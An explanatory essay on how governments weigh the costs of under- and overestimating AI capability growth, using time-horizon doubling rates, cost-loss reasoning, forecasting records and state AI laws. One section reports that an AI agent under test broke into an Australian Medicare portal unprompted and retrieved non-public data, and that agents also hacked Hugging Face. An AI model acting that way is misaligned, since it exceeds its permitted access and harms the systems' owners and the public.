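# The costs of underestimating and of overestimating AI capability growth

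## What does it mean to underestimate or overestimate AI capability growth?

AI capability growth is the rate at which the best AI systems become able to do harder or longer tasks. An estimate of that rate is an underestimate if it turns out lower than the actual rate, and an overestimate if it turns out higher. Governments, public agencies and intergovernmental panels publish estimates of what AI systems can do now and what they will be able to do in a few years. Ministries use these estimates to decide how much to spend on defences, which laws to draft and how soon.

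Two documents from 2026 supply much of the official vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026.

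### Capability, use and effect

People who disagree about whether a forecast was too high are often talking about different quantities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes between the technology itself, access to it, its adoption in firms and public services, its spread across an economy, and the economic results. Most confusion comes from mixing up what the best systems can do, how widely people use them, and what changes as a result of that use.

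Capability, adoption and effects move at different speeds. Bengio and colleagues note that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic AI systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Effects vary even between countries with access to the same systems. The UN panel contrasts a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. So neither the Danish data nor the fact that a billion people use conversational AI every week shows whether a high estimate of capability is correct.

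Even careful writers conflate capability with adoption. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against both "underestimating rapidly emerging capabilities" and overreacting to technical advances that may never translate into practical use. Only the first is necessarily an error about capability, since someone who overreacts may have judged capability correctly but misjudged adoption.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring about some dangers than others, because a criminal can use a new system to help with a cyberattack without the approval and training a hospital would need to use it. A dangerous capability can therefore have effects long before it shows up in any adoption survey.

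### Time horizons and doubling times

Judging whether growth beat a forecast requires a unit of measurement. The unit that official documents rely on is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how far AI systems can work on their own. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

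A system's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. For the best systems of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of just over two hours at 50% success and about 25 minutes at 80%. Two officials can therefore quote very different horizons for the same system and both be right. The tasks are also mostly well-specified software work, without the incomplete information and coordination problems of a real project, so the horizon may overstate what the system can do in practice.

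If the horizon has a doubling time of d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts. Bengio and colleagues use seven months for the 80% horizon, and the UN panel gives a range of four to seven months. The last column below is calculated from these rates, assuming each holds for two years.

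| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Bengio and colleagues, 80% horizon, over six years | about 11-fold |
| 196 days | METR, 50% horizon, 2019 to 2025 | about 13-fold |
| 131 days | METR, 50% horizon, since 2023 | about 48-fold |
| 4 months | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, fast end of its range | 64-fold |
| 89 days | METR, 50% horizon, since 2024 | about 300-fold |

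Even estimates of the doubling time as close as seven months and four months lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of six after two years. In January 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. After two years, that would reach about 57 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) if it doubled every seven months, and about 341 hours (two months of full-time work) if it doubled every four.

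An error in the starting level doesn't compound the way an error in the growth rate does. If today's horizon is really twice the measured value, a forecast based on the measurement will be too low by a factor of two both next year and the year after. With an error in the rate, the forecast gets further off over time. The ratio between the four-month and seven-month paths doubles about every nine months. A rate error is hard to catch early because the paths start close together. After six months, the faster path is only about 1.6 times as high as the slower one, and METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a single new measurement could easily fit both paths.

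For a government, the same error means lost time. Growth by a factor of 64 takes 42 months at the slower rate and 24 at the faster. Suppose an agency has a lead time of 30 months, which is the time it needs between deciding to prepare and being ready. If it starts now, it will be ready a year early at the slower rate but six months late at the faster one. The agency needs enough warning time, which is the interval between a credible signal that a capability is coming and the capability's arrival.

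The correct rate is disputed, partly because estimates depend on the tasks used to measure it. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models in the two calculations were mostly the same. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period of data. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the acceleration but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The older trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that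 her month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### Misses, false alarms and the cost-loss rule

An estimate is a judgment of how likely something is. A decision also depends on the drawbacks of acting and the losses it would prevent, so two governments can accept the same estimate and sensibly do different things. Both official bodies limit themselves to estimates. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

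Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to relate forecasts to their consequences. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on the road as an example. A user can pay a cost C for protection, or risk a loss L if the ice comes. There are four possible outcomes, since the event may or may not happen and the user may or may not have paid for protection. The same four apply to a warning that AI systems will soon be able to do something dangerous.

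| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, protection bought | Hit: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
| No warning, no protection | Miss: costs L | Correct silence: costs nothing |

People tend to forget that a hit also has a cost. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, computes a forecasting system's average expense by charging C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss, then dividing the total by the number of forecasts.

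Protection costs C whatever happens. Going without it costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss that protection would prevent. If the measure would halve the damage, for example, L is half the damage. Protection is therefore cheaper when pL is larger than C, or when p is larger than C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example in which protection costs one tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

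In an invented AI example, a ministry can spend 20 million to harden hospital networks against a type of automated attack that would otherwise cost 200 million, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Advisers put the chance of such an attack within two years at 15%. The ministry should prepare, because doing nothing would cost 30 million on average. Over a hundred independent decisions like this one, if the 15% estimate is accurate, preparing every time would cost 2 billion, while never preparing would cost 3 billion on average. About 85 of the hundred warnings would still be false alarms, so a minister who judged the advisers by how often their warnings came true would sack them, even though acting on those warnings saved about 1 billion.

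With the same figures, if the true probability is 15% and the advisers say 5%, the ministry stands down and is 10 million worse off on average. If they say 40%, nothing changes, because the ministry would have prepared anyway. For this one decision, an error does damage only when it moves the estimate across the threshold. An underestimate is therefore different from a miss, because a forecast can be too low without leaving anyone unwarned. One attack also doesn't prove that 15% was too low, since events with a 15% chance do happen.

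In this example, a miss leaves the ministry 180 million worse off than if it had prepared, and a false alarm leaves it 20 million worse off than if it had done nothing, so a miss costs nine times as much. For estimates of a quantity such as the growth rate, the corresponding figure is the cost ratio, which is the cost of an underestimate divided by the cost of an overestimate of the same size. A loss function is more general and assigns a cost to every possible error based on its size and direction.

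The weather model fits AI imperfectly. A roads department faces the same choice every winter night, so it can check whether its 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten and judge its rule by the average cost over many nights. A particular AI capability arrives only once, and nobody has good figures for L. The simple rule also assumes that people respond to each warning as they did to the last. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when false alarms make people stop listening (the cry-wolf effect), the best threshold for issuing a warning can be higher than C/L.

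### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting early on thin evidence may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also described this dilemma. It gave a milder account of the risk of acting early (measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary") and a more severe account of the risk of waiting, which could "even make mitigation impossible".

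The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted a narrower version of the term in July 2026. In its definition, policymakers need evidence to decide, but that evidence might come too late. This omits the harm that a premature measure can do. UN News (2026) explained the dilemma to the public in the same way. After listing remedies such as tests that are harder to outgrow and monitoring of systems after release, the panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Those are remedies for slow measurement. On the fuller definition, better measurement helps, but someone still has to choose which mistake to risk in the meantime.

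AI developers also use the term. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind concede that precautions taken on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but hold that waiting for conclusive evidence is "not a viable option for severe harms". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) They prepare now for some risks and defer others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, because they expect to see the deferred risks coming in time to develop mitigations.

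Under the cost-loss rule, insisting on conclusive evidence means setting the probability threshold for action close to 100%, which makes sense only if acting costs nearly as much as the loss it prevents. But the rule covers only two choices, acting and not acting, and a government can also wait and reassess. Waiting can be the best choice if better evidence will arrive with enough time left to prepare. If preparing takes longer than the remaining warning time, waiting has the same effect as deciding not to act.

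### Three things that "bias" can mean

A proposal to "bias" official estimates upwards could mean any of three practices, which have little in common except that each produces a higher estimate.

Suppose an agency's model gives a doubling time of six months, or 16-fold growth over two years, but the agency's earlier forecasts of the same kind were about half of what happened. If the agency thinks the fault persists, it should double the forecast to 32-fold, which is then the growth it actually expects. This is bias correction, an adjustment for past errors that ran in one direction, and its aim is accuracy. If the correction is sound, some later forecasts should be too high and others too low. A forecaster who notices, as Cotra did, that she has been too low *again* has a reason to consider bias correction, whatever the consequences of the errors.

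An agency that shades its forecast still thinks 16 is the best estimate, but publishes 32 because an underestimate would do more harm than an overestimate. If the shading works as intended, its published figures will usually be too high. A reader who sees only the number 32 cannot tell whether it is the agency's best estimate or a shaded one. This matters because readers set their own thresholds for acting. Suppose a ministry already acts at a probability of 10% because misses are so harmful. If someone has also shaded the probability upwards, the ministry will act when the true probability is perhaps 6%, because the same asymmetry has been counted twice.

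The agency can keep the two figures separate by publishing a planning case alongside its best estimate of 16-fold growth. The planning case is a deliberately demanding scenario, say 64-fold growth, labelled as the one ministries should use to size their preparations, and nobody has to believe it is likely.

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that could serve as planning cases. In the first, progress stalls. In the last, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. They treat all four as plausible, report little expert agreement on which is most likely, and call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". A government could adopt the last scenario as its planning case without changing how likely it thinks any of them is. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm each kind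 of unpreparedness would cause, which the scenarios don't show.

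## Have recent AI forecasts been too low or too high?

A government deciding whether to risk underestimating or overestimating AI progress needs to know how often forecasters have made each error, as well as how much harm each does. Most forecasters whose predictions about AI capability tests have come due since 2022 expected too little progress. The best-known exception is a group that expected extremely fast progress, but by November 2026 its members thought they had become too cautious. Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and public opinion have a more mixed record.

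### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament the institute ran in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and the others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Language models later did much better than either group expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Experts had given the result a probability of 21.4%, and superforecasters 9.3%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across these questions and two other benchmarks, experts gave what actually happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

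These four results all reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. General pessimism about technology can't explain the low AI forecasts, because the participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of those questions concerned things that change slowly.

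Experts' forecasts were still too low three years later. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute published the results. The test is small, though. A reader pointed out under the post that the hard set had 15 problems, of which the leading models had each solved one when the panel answered. GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five, four more than those models.

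Most forecasts on other measures were also too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In 2025 he had predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached it in April. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that developments they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

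Todd says his forecasts were too low because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, but if it had faded, the same method would have produced forecasts that were too high. Many of the recent underestimates may therefore come from one wrong guess about a trend, which makes them weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

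### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on their predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed those predictions.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
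| Cybench, professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. The survey's respondents weren't typical. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That may be why they did better than the experts in the 2022 tournament, though they also had to predict a much shorter period. The half who expected such machines were no more accurate than the rest.

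The largest benchmark error was on hacking, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents doubted that progress would continue on such hard tasks. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A good average record offers limited reassurance to a security ministry, which would care much more about these two errors than about an accurate forecast of mathematics scores.

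### AI 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over software development and then become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

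The grade depends partly on the averaging method. The 65% figure combines categories of prediction, while a simple average of the individual predictions gave 75% even in February. The grade also depends on what counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, so the model was accurate on that measure. The curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error, was much too fast, since the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times its pace.

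Meanwhile, the group's newer forecasts were proving too slow. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that AI systems had improved at working on software by themselves faster than the group had expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. (His test is whether an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.)

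A bigger revision came after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research.

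Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had put the probability of such a large effect below 4%. METR's staff seem to have been surprised too. They had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

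This evidence is harder to check than a benchmark score. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers only one company and relies partly on its unreleased models. AI's role in the acceleration is also disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that appears to attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Still, if METR is roughly right, *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast on most of the measures its authors graded, but too slow on the measure most important to its scenario.

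### Benchmarks and real work

Naam mainly argues that forecasts based on benchmarks have greatly overestimated AI's performance on real work. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often AI systems succeed at tasks their own staff give them. The systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates of METR's time horizon from capability scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100, and the gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October 2026.

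Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might need only a tenth as long. Even a tenfold correction would leave the estimates three or four times too high. Staff may also hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hold down the success rate. Still, Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that a correct benchmark forecast also correctly predicts what AI can do in an office or a laboratory.

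### Too low on capability, too high on effects

The same people can underestimate capability and overestimate its effects. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points but overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three. They could seem too cautious or alarmist, depending on which result a reader looked at.

They underestimated revenue, though, expecting only about half of what AI companies went on to earn. Superforecasters also underestimated it. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. But customers can spend heavily on AI before it makes much difference to national output. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

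People who expect large advances in AI do not necessarily expect much faster economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, yet predicted annual American GDP growth of only 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Ten years of growth at 2.5% would leave the economy about 5% larger than ten years at 2.0%.

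The average economist in the survey gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI systems can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, they surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the experts predicted growth of only about 4%. Their reasons for expecting growth to stay near its trend included slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

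Nobody knows yet whether the survey or the baselines will prove more accurate. An agency that publishes a low official growth forecast hasn't necessarily underestimated AI, because it may expect AI to become very capable but be adopted slowly. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

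A forecaster's good record on AI capabilities is a poor guide to their judgment about politics or culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and finds that its technical predictions held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Extending trend lines has worked well for AI capabilities, but politics often has no comparable trend to extend.

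### Correcting for past errors

Forecasts that repeatedly err in one direction justify a correction, but the right correction depends on whose forecasts an agency uses. In February 2026, an agency that relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had good reason to raise its estimates of benchmark progress, while one that relied on *AI 2027* had good reason to slow the scenario's pace by about a third. Assuming that all AI forecasts are too low would have improved the first agency's estimates and made the second's worse.

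An agency that adjusts forecasts for a past error also has to stop once forecasters have fixed it. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so an agency that raised his newer forecasts would be correcting the same error twice. An agency that slowed the pace forecast in *AI 2027* by a third in February would have needed to reconsider by November. If the fast trend since 2024 fades, many forecasters who have just learned to trust it will make forecasts that are too high at the same time.

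None of these forecasts was an official estimate. An agency that wants to correct its own bias has to publish dated, numerical forecasts and then score them, as the AI Futures Project did. Even a long record of estimates that were too low would not justify shading, because the case for shading depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

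## What does it cost when estimates are too low?

An underestimate does harm when it leads an agency to start preparing later, or to prepare for less, than it otherwise would have. The agency loses warning time, its staff and legal powers aren't ready when the capability arrives, and whatever it improvised in the meantime may be hard to replace. The loss of time follows directly from starting later, and events in 2026 illustrate the lack of readiness. There is less evidence that weak arrangements become permanent.

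### Lost warning time

Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to prepare for AI systems that can complete tasks 16 times as long as they can now, an increase of four doublings. If the maximum task length doubles every seven months, those systems arrive in 28 months and the regulator is ready four months early. If it doubles every four months, they arrive in 16 months and the regulator is eight months late. By then the maximum will have doubled twice more, so the regulator will be testing systems that can handle tasks four times as long as its tests were designed for.

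A regulator that needs T months to prepare for a capability n doublings away will be late by T − nd months, where d is the doubling time in months. Here the regulator is ready on time only if the doubling time is at least six months, and the UN panel's range is four to seven. Any error in the estimated doubling time is multiplied by n, so errors matter more for distant capabilities. If the estimate is three months too long, the regulator will be 12 months later than it expects for a capability four doublings away, and 24 months later for one eight doublings away.

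A regulator that starts today will be eight months late on the faster path whatever forecast it believes, but a low estimate can delay it further. An official who trusts the seven-month figure will think there are four months to spare and may well use them for something more pressing. The regulator will then be ready in month 28, a year after the capability arrived, when systems can handle tasks eight times as long as those it prepared for.

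An accurate forecast would have saved those four months. It would also have shown that the normal 24-month programme couldn't finish in time, which is a reason to look for stopgaps such as borrowing testers from another agency. The forecast would have had to come at least eight months earlier to prevent the delay entirely.

### Why money can't always make up for a late start

A late regulator can ask for a bigger budget, but money speeds up only some of the work. Suppose 14 of the 24 months go on steps that must happen in sequence, such as passing a law, writing rules under it and trying them out. Twice as many people could do the other ten months of work in half the time. Doubling the staff would then cut the total to 19 months, which is still three months late on the faster path. Even an unlimited budget couldn't cut it below 14 months. At that speed, a regulator that started at once would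 finish in time, but one that waited four months would be two months late.

Hiring is slow partly because few people can judge advanced AI systems, and AI companies also want to hire those people. *The Cost of Staying Ahead* (City Zero, 2026) summarises an April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The office found that agencies had trouble recruiting specialists who could evaluate contractors' proposals for AI systems. Such an agency can buy an AI system faster than it can hire someone who can tell whether the system works.

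Testing methods also take time to develop, because finding out how long a month-long task takes a skilled person requires somebody to spend a month doing it. Adding more people produces more measurements, but no sooner, and if the task turns out to have a fault, they have to start again. Even METR, which specialises in such measurements, had human completion times for only a few of its longest tasks in January 2026.

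Passing a law requires legislative sessions, votes and signatures, and the law usually gives the people it affects time to comply. Two American states that wanted to act show how long this takes.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers' safety practices, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. Over that period, the time horizon would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months and about 22-fold if it doubled every four.

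The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a version from before final passage) lets the state charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so lack of money doesn't explain the gap. The same text gives the responsible agency until 1 January 2029 to publish its first report on safety incidents.

Illinois will not require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, their own written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, until 2028. The requirement for independent audits starts on the same day. The delay is less damaging than it would appear from the growth figures alone, because California has required leading developers to maintain and publish such frameworks since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Once the Illinois duty begins, developers will have to review their frameworks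 every year, so they can update their precautions for more capable systems without waiting for a new law.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

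Setting up the office that will enforce the law has taken most of that time. The state announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after Hochul signed the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the state's financial regulator had already begun the work. In November, New York opened a registration portal for developers and launched a centre to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The state had announced the centre in January, with $55 million in funding, according to The Paypers. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the law was due to take effect, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

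These dates are good evidence that lead times are long even where a government has political support and money, but not that anyone underestimated AI. The Illinois bill sets its 2028 date without forecasting what AI will be able to do by then, and legislators may have chosen it to give developers and auditors time to prepare. New York may also be ready on schedule, but whether that is early enough depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, which nobody can yet settle.

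### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent, which had been researching medical spending, retrieved non-public data, although the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct most of what followed.

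| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
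| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the government about the breach it had found. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that its response was "not good enough", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. But the longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it while reviewing past training and testing, after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Australia's security agencies had not detected it.

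The government then took nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to the people responsible for national policy. On 19 September an aide to the minister asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, which Australia had launched earlier that year. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had focused on verifying and containing the breach. So nobody consulted the institute during the first nine days of the country's first known breach of this kind.

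Even then, officials depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing. The UN panel found the same dependence more widely. Kumari's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* reports the panel's complaint that AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, so governments rely on whatever the companies choose to disclose. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's judgment that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic".

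Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If Australia had received a report within 72 hours of 12 August, it would have known about the Medicare breach almost four weeks earlier. But the breach probably wouldn't qualify under the Illinois bill, because an agent that steals health-spending statistics doesn't cause the kinds of harm the bill covers. Its definition includes incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

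A government that hears only about catastrophes misses small incidents that could reveal what AI systems can do. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it showed that an agent could break into a government server when nobody had asked it to. Officials who don't hear about such incidents have less reason to raise their estimates, so poor preparation for one capability can lead them to underestimate the next.

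### Do weak arrangements become permanent?

A government that underestimates AI capability growth may create a weak institution. The worry about lock-in is that this institution gets harder to replace, so the harm could continue even after the government discovers its mistake. Companies build compliance departments around the existing rules, officials defend the rules they negotiated, and legislators elsewhere copy rules that have already been through one political fight.

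Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this to a software team's hasty patches. Each new feature takes more work to build on a poor foundation, until the team has to stop and rebuild. They argue that the US government is adding such patches to its technology policy. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Their argument rests on an analogy, though, and because that restriction was lifted so quickly, it doesn't show that weak arrangements are hard to remove.

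New York's RAISE Act provides better evidence. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required annual independent audits of large developers. California enacted its own, weaker law in September, and in December Hochul and legislators agreed to bring New York's act closer to it. The final act does not require annual audits, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the agreement also lowered the penalties. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul says the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates "a unified benchmark".

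The order of events fits the lock-in argument well. New York's legislature voted for stronger rules, California adopted weaker ones, and New York's governor then treated California's as the benchmark. But she might have softened the bill even without California's law. Eight days before she signed it, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome" standard, and Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, described late attempts by the industry to kill it. California's law at least gave her an existing text to settle on.

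Some parts of New York's bill stayed as strict or became stricter when it moved towards California's law. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, so the final act covers some smaller disasters that the original bill didn't.

Illinois then went further than both states. SB 315 borrows many of its main obligations from the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But it also brought back the annual audits that New York had dropped, despite objections from TechNet, a technology industry group. Anthropic, one of the companies the law would regulate, supported the bill, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic's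 support is evidence against the idea that regulated companies always defend the weakest existing rule.

The thresholds and fines in these laws have been harder to change than the duties. All three states cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois both cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a large developer, a first fine would therefore be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* argues that the three laws have become a de facto national standard, which gives the next state a strong reason to copy their figures.

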